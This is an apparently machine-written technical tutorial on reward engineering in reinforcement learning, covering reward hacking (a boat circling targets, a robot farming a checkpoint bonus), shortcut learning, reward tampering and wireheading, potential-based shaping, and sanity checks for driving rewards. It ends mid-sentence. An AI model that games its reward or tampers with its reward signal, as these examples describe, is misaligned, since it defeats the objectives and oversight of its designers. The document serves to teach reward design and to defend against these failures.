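# Reward hacking, shortcut learning and reward overwriting in engineered reward functions

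## Rewards built from several terms and three ways they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, so the reward defines the task. Research benchmarks usually come with a reward, but in most engineering projects someone has to write one, usually as a sum of several terms: one for the task itself, and others for hints, penalties and encouragement to explore. Such a sum can fail in at least three ways. In reward hacking, the program finds a loophole that earns a high reward without doing the task. In shortcut learning, it learns a pattern that happened to accompany reward in training but fails elsewhere. In what this report calls reward overwriting, the task's own reward is no longer the target of training, because another term outweighs it or because the program has altered the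 reward itself.

### A delivery robot and its reward

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel through an office building to a door. The robot's control program is the agent, and the building is its environment. The state at each step consists of the floor cell the robot occupies, the direction it faces and the address on the parcel. The agent then picks one of three actions, which are to move one cell ahead, left or right, turning to face the way it moves. It cannot reverse. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. On a wet floor, for example, a command to go ahead sometimes leaves the robot where it was. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

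After every move the agent receives a reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task) is the return, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A reward of 10 on the twentieth move adds about 8.3 to the return with γ = 0.99 and the full 10 with γ = 1. The sums below use γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

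An episode ends when the robot reaches the door or after 200 moves, whichever comes first, and the shortest route takes 20 moves. The designer writes this reward for each move:

r = 10 × delivery − 0.1 × energy + 1 × checkpoint + 0.5 × novelty

| Term | When it equals 1 (otherwise 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery (the task reward) | the robot reaches the door | 10 |
| Energy | every move | −0.1 |
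| Checkpoint | the robot enters a marked cell, 8 moves along the route | 1 |
| Novelty | the robot enters a cell missing from its table of visited cells | 0.5 |

This reward is a weighted sum, a common form, and every term except delivery is auxiliary. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard simulated walking task, whose hand-built reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort.

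The true objective is to deliver a parcel promptly to the right door, and none of these numbers is the same as that objective. A task metric, such as the share of parcels that arrive within 30 moves, measures that objective but is not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging such metrics separately, because a policy optimises the reward as implemented rather than the intent behind it.

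### Why designers add terms

Rewarding only delivery would be safer in one respect, because the reward would contain no hints to exploit, but it would be very hard to learn from. A robot that picks among three actions at random has one chance in about 3.5 billion of following a given 20-move route. Random wandering will reach the door more often than that, but most episodes early in training may still end without a delivery. If every episode has the same return, a learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy over another. Yu and colleagues call this kind of success-only reward extremely sparse and inefficient. The problem is worse in the dungeon game NetHack, where the final goal is easy to detect but reached so rarely that rewarding it alone gives agents no usable signal.

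Delay makes matters worse, because when the reward arrives at the end of a long drive, it is hard to tell which earlier decisions earned it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give this as one reason designers are tempted to use reward shaping, which means training on the true reward plus an extra reward that encourages generally useful behaviour. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed had shaped rewards. They advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes and let the agent find out how to reach them. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under certain conditions, but the robot's checkpoint bonus is not potential-based.

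Rewards for delivery and checkpoints are external, or extrinsic, because they depend on outcomes in the building. The novelty bonus is internal, or intrinsic, because it depends on the robot's own history. The terms come from psychology, where extrinsic motivation comes from an anticipated reward and intrinsic motivation from enjoyment of the activity itself (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024, *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*). The energy penalty could be classed as either, since the battery is part of the robot but its owner pays for the electricity. A common way to combine the two kinds is a weighted sum, which Yu and colleagues write as r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

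### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to earn high reward for behaviour that scores low on the true objective. The robot's checkpoint bonus has a loophole because the robot receives it every time it enters the cell. The robot can make four right turns to return to the same cell and collect the bonus again.

The returns in this paragraph exclude the novelty bonus. Driving straight to the door earns 10 for the delivery and 1 for the checkpoint, less 2 for energy, a return of 9. Driving to the checkpoint and circling it until time runs out earns 49 checkpoint bonuses, less 20 for energy, a return of 29. A policy that could observe the time remaining would do better still. It would circle 45 times, wasting 180 moves, and deliver the parcel on the last permitted move, for a return of 36. Repeating a cycle that adds reward from an auxiliary term each time is called farming.

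OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known real example of this failure, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect racing. The boat found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and travelled the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, so the score alone would not have revealed the failure.

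Score and racing progress rise together when the player is trying to win the race, but they stopped doing so when training optimized the score alone. This is Goodhart's law, which economists usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses may ordinarily be a fair guide to how much it has cleaned, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

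*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, distinguishes reward hacks caused by a flawed reward signal from those caused by an under-constrained environment. When the reward is flawed, behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules misses the goal. When the environment is under-constrained, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent gets round the challenge through a bug or an omission. The first problem generally calls for changing what earns reward, and the second for fixing the bug or adding an explicit rule.

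They classify CoastRunners as a case of flawed rewards, but conclude from it that a reward function can only be judged together with its environment. The boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. The robot's designer can likewise change the reward, by giving the checkpoint bonus only once per episode, or change the environment, by moving the checkpoint to a one-way corridor where the robot can't circle.

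Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between categories is fuzzy. One of their StarCraft II cases shows that the label depends partly on the repair. Agents learned to leave the zone in which they controlled their units, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. The catalogue lists this as an environment failure because the designers changed the zone's boundary logic. If they had penalised the handover instead, it would have been listed as a reward failure. A collection of surprising anecdotes can establish that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often they happen.

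### Shortcut learning

Suppose that every building used in training had a yellow stripe on the floor that led to the correct door. The robot can learn to follow the stripe and ignore the address on the parcel. It will then deliver every parcel in training, but in a new building where the stripe leads to the loading bay, it will drive there whatever the address.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow language instructions, gives a definition that closely fits this case. Let T be the task, U the visual information needed for it, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. In training, T and Z are statistically dependent, meaning that their mutual information, I(T;Z), is above zero and seeing one helps to predict the other. The intended policy chooses actions based on U and T, written π(A | U, T). A shortcut policy uses Z instead of T, written π(A | U, Z). For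 the delivery robot, T is the address, U the layout of walls and doors, and Z the stripe.

A robot can learn a shortcut even when no term of the reward is at fault. Here, delivery earned a reward of 10, and the robot delivered. This makes a shortcut harder to detect during training than a hack. A task metric will catch the circling robot because its delivery rate is poor despite its high return, but the stripe-following robot has a good return and a good delivery rate until the building changes.

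*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted superficial cues in the prompts of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. The agents relied on the cues more as the correlation between cue and task rose, and the shortcuts largely disappeared when it was below about 80 percent. The datasets were synthetic and the cues deliberate, so this figure should not be treated as a safe limit elsewhere. An agent's own behaviour can also help to create such a correlation, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. For example, a robot that always takes the same route can come to judge its position by the number of moves it has made, and then turn into a wall after one detour.

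The designer can make a similar mistake. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that people write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind and check that it leads to the right behaviour there. A reward tuned in dry corridors, with no term for skidding, may favour reckless driving on a wet floor. The policy can then pursue the written reward perfectly well and still drive recklessly, because the reward doesn't suit the new conditions.

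### Reward overwriting

Reward overwriting covers two mechanisms. One is displacement, in which an auxiliary term outweighs the task reward and the policy follows the auxiliary term. With the novelty bonus back in the robot's reward, driving straight to the door earns 19, which is the earlier 9 plus 0.5 for each of 20 new cells. Touring a large building for 200 moves, without entering the same cell twice or delivering, earns 80, which is 100 for novelty minus 20 for energy. The tour earns more because the robot can receive the novelty bonus of 0.5 up to 200 times but the delivery reward of 10 only once. Delivery also ends the episode, so the robot can't earn any more novelty bonuses.

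A term can also come to dominate the reward by reinforcing itself. Amodei and colleagues describe an advertising system that counts clicks to find out which advertisements are useful and shows the popular ones in larger type. The larger type brings more clicks, which count as further popularity, until the clicks mostly reflect this feedback rather than usefulness.

The other mechanism is reward tampering, in which the agent changes the reward function or its input data instead of the outcome the function was meant to measure. The robot's novelty bonus depends on a table of visited cells. Suppose a restart wipes the table and bumping the charging dock triggers a restart. A robot that learns to bump the dock every few moves can repeatedly collect the bonus for the same handful of cells without exploring anything new. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt,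 Hutter and colleagues (2021) define the problem as the agent inappropriately influencing the reward process itself, whether the function or its inputs. They considered the agents of 2021 mostly incapable of serious tampering. Wiping the table by bumping the dock, however, would take much less capability than rewriting source code.

The three failures overlap. Circling the checkpoint is both reward hacking and displacement, since the agent pursues the checkpoint bonus instead of delivery. Bumping the dock is tampering, but most people would also call it a hack. "Reward overwriting" is only a descriptive label, and published work mostly uses the terms reward tampering, wireheading or unsafe shaping. Wireheading, named after experiments with electrodes in the brain's reward centres, usually means much the same as tampering. Unsafe shaping, as Knox and colleagues use the term, is shaping without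 a known guarantee or a persuasive argument that it does no harm, and it would include much of what is here called displacement.

Papers also define these categories differently. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming a reward function as tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists tampering and wireheading as separate items among six categories of reward hacking, and uses the word "shortcuts" for loopholes in the reward. Papers are therefore easier to compare by what the agent did than by the label each one uses. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that the distinction still matters for repairs, because a badly specified reward needs a better specification, whereas tampering calls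 for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. For example, rewriting the novelty formula will not help while the robot can still wipe the table.

### The order of work

After writing the sum, the designer works out which behaviour the added terms make optimal and compares the returns of good and bad routes on paper, as above, before any training. The designer then adds exploration bonuses and other internal rewards one at a time, because they change as the agent learns and are harder to check by hand. The next tests are whether any action can reach the data used to compute the reward, and whether the policy still works when a convenient cue, such as the stripe, points the wrong way. During training, somebody has to watch whether the reward and the task metric diverge. If they do, the designer changes the reward or the environment and repeats all the checks, starting with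 those on paper.

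## How added terms change which behaviour is optimal

The delivery robot received more reward for circling its checkpoint than for delivering its parcel. A simplified version of the task shows how much lowering the checkpoint's weight helps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each of five checkpoints on the way gives a reward of w every time the robot enters it, and there are no other rewards. The robot can also circle one checkpoint, re-entering it every 4 steps.

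### How small a weight has to be

The sums here leave out discounting and the few steps the robot needs to reach the checkpoint. Circling for a whole episode of 200 steps earns 50w, while driving to the goal earns 10 + 5w. Circling earns more when 50w > 10 + 5w, which means when w is above 10/45, or about 0.22. In an episode of 1,000 steps circling earns 250w, and the threshold falls to 10/245, or about 0.041. For a goal reward R, n checkpoints, an episode of T steps and a loop of k steps, the threshold is

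w* = R / (T/k − n)

| Episode length | Steps per loop | Circling earns | Finishing earns | Circling wins when w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 50w | 10 + 5w | 0.22 |
| 200 | 2 | 100w | 10 + 5w | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 250w | 10 + 5w | 0.041 |

A weight is safe only for a particular horizon and environment. Suppose a designer chooses w = 0.1 after testing 200-step episodes, in which finishing earns 10.5 and circling earns 5. A colleague later raises the limit to 1,000 steps so that the robot can work in larger buildings. With the same reward function, circling now earns 25 and finishing still earns 10.5. Giving the robot a reverse gear, so that it can re-enter the checkpoint every 2 steps, would also roughly halve the threshold.

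Under discounting, raising γ acts much like lengthening the episode. A loop that gives reward w now and every 4 steps forever has a discounted return of w/(1 − γ⁴), which is about 25w at γ = 0.99 and about 250w at γ = 0.999.

The thresholds also leave out the option of circling first and delivering just in time, which beats the direct route at any positive w. Circling stops being worthwhile only when the penalty for a lap is at least as large as its reward. If every step carried a penalty of c, a 4-step lap would earn w − 4c, so extra laps would never help if w were at most 4c, however long the episode. For a 2-step loop, w would have to be at most 2c.

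### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known example of a loop that accumulates reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn both to balance a bicycle and to ride it to a particular place. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that a bonus for progress led the agent to ride in circles and collect the bonus instead of reaching the goal. Such a loop yields a net reward whenever the agent is rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away. On a circle 40 metres across, with the goal far away, each lap earns the bonus for about 40 metres of progress and leaves the bicycle where it started.

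*Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), describes the bicycle example differently, with a bonus for balancing. That bonus would accumulate for as long as the bicycle stayed upright, and circling would be optimal if turning towards the goal risked a fall. The difference matters for the repair, because penalising movement away from the goal would fix a bonus for progress but not a bonus for balancing.

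The same slides describe a soccer robot with a reward for scoring and an added reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Parr names no experiment for this, so it is better taken as an illustration than as evidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the checkpoint, but the loop may last only a step or two, which would make the threshold low.

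### Potential-based shaping

If retreat costs exactly what the matching advance paid, a round trip earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999, prompted by the bicycle. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then adds this to the task reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, … up to s_T, the discounted payments add up as follows:

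[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

Take a loop of four states, A, B, C and D, with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 1.

| Move | Potential before and after | Payment at γ = 1 | Discounted payment at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
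| A to B | 0, 1 | +1 | +0.9900 |
| B to C | 1, 2 | +1 | +0.9702 |
| C to D | 2, 1 | −1 | −0.9899 |
| D to A | 1, 0 | −1 | −0.9703 |
| Whole lap | | 0 | 0 |

The γ in the formula has to match the learner's discount factor. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes omit γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). At γ = 0.99, a lap from A would then yield about 0.04, because the positive rewards come before the negative ones and are discounted less. That is small here, but it grows in proportion to the potentials.

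Now suppose the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks towards zero, so the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total. The robot cannot influence its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. If Φ(s₀) is 2, returns of 10 and 7 become 8 and 5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which one is best.

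A lap can still earn a positive amount, but Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from looping being profitable. Subtracting 2 from each potential in the example gives A a potential of −2. At γ = 0.99, the first lap from A then earns about 0.08. Circling forever earns 2 in total from shaping, but so does every other policy that starts at A, so shaping gives the loop no advantage.

By the converse of the theorem, no other form of shaping based on single transitions is safe in every environment, but a bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular one. The designer has to show that case by case, or the bonus counts as unsafe shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations of a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

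### Episodes that end

Most training uses episodes of finite length, so the shaping term for the final state does not vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return of an H-step episode as the original return plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The final state s_H depends on the policy, so the shaping can favour one policy over another.

For example, suppose the robot's checkpoint bonus is replaced with a potential of w for each checkpoint it has passed, the door has a potential of zero, and γ is 1. A robot that delivers gains 5w on the way, loses 5w on its last move and ends with 10. A robot that passes all five checkpoints and parks outside the door until time runs out keeps its 5w, so parking earns more than delivering whenever w is above 2.

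Grześ's 2017 remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. The parked robot then loses 5w on its last step and ends with a return of zero. However, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes, every episode that fails to reach the goal now has the same return. An algorithm that learns only from episode totals would get no help from the shaping. The paper instead keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes and relies on the rest of its training procedure to recover the optimal policy.

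The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change, provided that each shaping reward uses the potential of s at the time the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ at the time the agent arrives. This matters for learners that reuse stored transitions. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the arrival potential in a stored transition breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current potential keeps the static form, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) puts novelty bonuses into potential-based form.

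### Learning speed and the task reward

The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, not how fast an agent finds them. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Potential-based shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values equal the potential. The shaping therefore amounts to a first guess at the value of each state. Bahrpeyma limits the equivalence to learners that store their estimates in a table and choose actions by comparing those estimates within a state, and cautions against extending it to neural networks without qualification.

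A potential that estimates the value of each state well can greatly speed up learning. Parr points out that if the potential equals the true optimal value of every state, value iteration (a standard method of computing those values) converges in one pass from a starting estimate of zero. A bad estimate wastes exploration and slows learning, but doesn't change the optimal policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based terms were much more robust to changes of scale, which reduces the need to tune each weight.

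The theorem also does not correct a flawed task reward. Adding potential-based hints to the CoastRunners score would have preserved the ranking of policies by score, so circling the lagoon would still have ranked above any race that scored less.

Another way to limit the influence of shaping rewards is to remove them before training ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that gradually reduces the shaping rewards. The final reward is then the task reward alone, and any faults in it remain.

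### When a proxy is unhackable

Most hand-written rewards contain terms that do change the ranking of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether such a reward could still be safe to train on. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable if the set of available policies contains a pair, π and π′, for which

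J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The definition covers every pair of policies, not only optimal ones, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop.

A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or if one is trivial, meaning all policies have the same return under it. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable.

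Their answer depends on a simple property of returns. One can add up an episode's rewards in order of time, or count how often the agent took each action in each state and multiply by the reward for doing so. The second method gives

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Return is therefore linear in these visit counts. For the simplified robot, it is 10 times the expected number of deliveries plus w times the expected number of checkpoint entries.

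Each policy can be represented as a point in a space of visit counts. Return is linear in these counts, so the policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat surface. For two rewards, two such surfaces pass through any given policy. Suppose that policy can change slightly in every direction. If the surfaces cross, a small change to the policy can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The pair is also hackable if the surfaces coincide but the returns increase in opposite directions. It is not hackable only if the surfaces coincide and the returns increase in the same direction, in which case linearity implies that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

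On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two rewards that are unhackable and not trivial must be equivalent. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any finite environment and any policy set that contains at least one policy along with every policy close enough to it. The theorem therefore also covers narrower sets, such as all policies within a small margin of the best return, or all policies that almost always take one particular action in each state.

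Suppose again that w = 0.1 and the limit is 200 steps, and that the true reward is for delivery alone. If the robot can only finish or circle for ever, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because finishing earns more than circling under both the true reward (10 against 0) and the proxy (10.5 against 5). Suppose instead that the robot can choose at random, with the same probability of circling each time it enters the checkpoint. If the direct route takes 20 steps, a circling probability of about 93 percent maximises the proxy return. This robot runs out of time on almost 4 percent of its parcels, but its proxy return is about 11.4, compared with 10.5 for finishing directly.

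Unhackability is easier to achieve when the set of policies is finite. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. For such a set, Skalse and colleagues show that any reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the original reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward at the first tie completes the pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, because otherwise all the policies tie at once and the second reward is trivial.

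This result is of limited use to a designer because the proof starts from the true reward, which the designer lacks, and the partner reward may differ from it only by a tie between policies. In an example with two states and two actions, rewards could produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. In each of those 12, only one pair of policies could be tied without making all four equal.

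### Leaving terms out

A proxy that contains only some of the true reward's terms can be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while the true values are 1 and 2.

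Ignoring differences between terms gives similarly mixed results. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that pays 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3). Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes, but a designer can seldom be sure that this condition holds.

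Allowing random policies makes even the previously safe proxies hackable. For example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives a return of 0.1 to a robot that cleans the attic one time in ten and does nothing else, and 0 to a robot that always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although its true return is 0.1 and the second robot's is 1. No sensible training run would end with either robot, so Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. No hacking can occur if the true and proxy rewards are unhackable under this definition, but rewards that count as hackable may never cause trouble either.

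### Limits on the damage

A designer may therefore care more about how much true return optimising the proxy can lose. For the simplified robot, the weight w limits this loss. Let d be the probability of delivery and c the expected number of checkpoint entries. A policy that earns at least as much proxy return as finishing satisfies 10d + wc ≥ 10 + 5w. If c cannot exceed 50, then 10(1 − d) ≤ 45w. At w = 0.1, any such policy delivers at least 55 percent of its parcels, but this guarantee shrinks as w rises and disappears at the threshold of 0.22.

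Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents alongside that of Skalse and colleagues. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose training could produce only robots that circle at random, and the best of them under the proxy delivers about 96 percent of parcels. This is not a hack if the reference policy is a hand-written controller that delivers 90 percent, but it is if the controller delivers them all. The definition fits engineering practice better because a team usually wants to know whether training has improved on what it already has.

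*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the 2022 theorem in a different way and extends it to errors in a learned model of the environment. Even with a correct reward, a model that is wrong about what actions do will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. The paper then calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan if we ignore disagreements smaller than a tolerance ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 0.1 percent of the probability on any move. With ε = 1, the safe horizon, measured as 1/(1 − γ), is about 32 steps. At 100 steps, a simpler version of the bound rules out only disagreements larger than 10, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. A longer horizon requires a more accurate model, much as it required a smaller checkpoint weight.

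Since few proxies are unhackable, Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the available policies, control how hard they optimise, or avoid relying on reward maximisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports stopping optimisation early in one case, where a single parameter controls how strongly a method favours language-model outputs with a high proxy reward. Under the paper's conditions, as this preference strengthens, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When hacking occurs, the true reward rises up to that turning point and then falls. The theorem does not locate the turning point, which depends on the true reward, so finding it requires some measurement other than the proxy.

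## Checking a reward function on paper before training

Imagining two episodes and adding up their rewards was enough to show, without any training, that the delivery robot earned more by circling the checkpoint than by delivering. Knox and colleagues based eight sanity checks for reward functions on this kind of arithmetic. They developed the checks on rewards for self-driving cars, but most of them apply to other tasks and none depends on a particular learning algorithm. A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a flaw, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is a warning that the designer should investigate further.

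| Check | What to write down | What counts as failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Each term, marked as an outcome or as a hint about how to behave | A hint without a known guarantee or a persuasive argument that it is safe | Put hints in a separate function, use a safe shaping method, or drop them |
| 2. Preference order | Pairs of episodes that people would rank the same way, with their returns | The worse episode has the higher return | The terms or weights that reverse the order |
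| 3. Indifference point | The returns of a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails | The break-even risk is higher than people would accept | The weights on success and failure |
| 4. Learnable loophole | An episode with some unwanted behaviour, and the same episode without it | The episode with the unwanted behaviour earns more | The term that rewards the behaviour |
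| 5. Missing attribute | Every outcome that matters to the people affected | No term measures one of these outcomes | Add a term for it |
| 6. Redundant attribute | The outcomes that each term measures | Two terms measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The reason for every past change to the reward | Someone changed the reward to make an agent perform better | Change it only to measure outcomes better, and tune hints separately |
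| 8. Incomplete specification | The reward, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step | One of these is missing | Fill the gap and give the reason for the choice |

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 20 km trip and loses C if it crashes, which ends the trip. A car that stays parked earns 0.

### Outcomes and hints

Stating in plain words what the return counts helps separate outcomes from hints. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid. If the agent loses 1 per step until it arrives, its return is minus the time taken, so the fastest route earns the highest return. If it earns 1 for every step towards the goal, its return is the number of such steps, and it can collect more of them by stepping back and forth than by arriving.

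The car's return is the distance it covers minus any penalty for crashing, and distance and crashes are both outcomes. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.25 for changing lanes, as one published reward did, that penalty is a hint about how to drive. It is a bad hint when the car should change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

A penalty for using fuel could also discourage the car from accelerating out of danger, so it may look as risky as a hint. Knox and colleagues answer that fuel is a real cost. If the weights are right, the agent will sacrifice one real outcome for another only when that makes the whole trip better. But the agent can collect more reward from a hint even as the trip gets worse.

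Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, including every one they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They confidently judged the rewards in 13 to be shaped and thought 2 more were arguable. The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on. The classification is partly subjective, because few papers say which terms express the task and which are there to help learning.

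The reviewers studied 10 of the 19 papers closely, and 8 of them had shaped rewards. None of the 8 separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one described a harmful effect. Its racing cars always steered toward the middle of the track and so missed the best line. The remedy is to write the true reward first and keep any shaping in a second function, preferably a potential-based one.

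### Crashing or staying parked

Knox calls comparing preference orders the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. The designer picks two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. For the car, one episode is a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, and the other is staying parked.

With a crash penalty of 5, the drive that ends in a crash earns 10 for the distance and loses 5, for a return of 5. Staying parked earns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash above the safe choice. The order is right only if the penalty, C, is more than 10. With a penalty of 100, the crash has a return of −90 and the reward function passes the check.

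Knox and colleagues applied this test to nine of the ten rewards they had studied closely, leaving out the tenth because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. The crash scored higher than staying parked under seven of the nine. The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates for five of them.

| Published reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
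| Vision-based driving from commands, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with traffic lights, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the intersection reward in this table puts the outcomes in the right order. It subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across, whereas the others add reward throughout the drive until the total is far larger than the collision penalty. The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, as much as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It subtracts 2 for leaving the lane during the crash, far more than for the damage.

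The papers did not always give speeds and distances, so Knox and colleagues assumed some of them to calculate these returns. For CARLA, for example, they assumed a 1 km route. They expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result, which seems likely given margins of several hundred points. One of the seven failures came from a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-world safety standards. Without it, 6 of 8 rewards fail.

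A reversed pair proves that a reward has a flaw but does not measure how serious the flaw is. Knox and colleagues suggest judging seriousness by how strongly people prefer one episode to the other, and this preference is among the strongest.

### How many crashes are acceptable

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour reckless driving. With a penalty of 100, the car's three returns are 20 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing halfway. Let p be the probability of arriving. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

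p × 20 + (1 − p) × (−90) = 0

which gives p = 90/110, or about 0.818. This is the indifference point. Any car that arrives more often than this has a higher expected return than one that stays parked, even if it crashes on 18 percent of its trips. Knox and colleagues convert the probability into a distance that is easier to compare with human driving:

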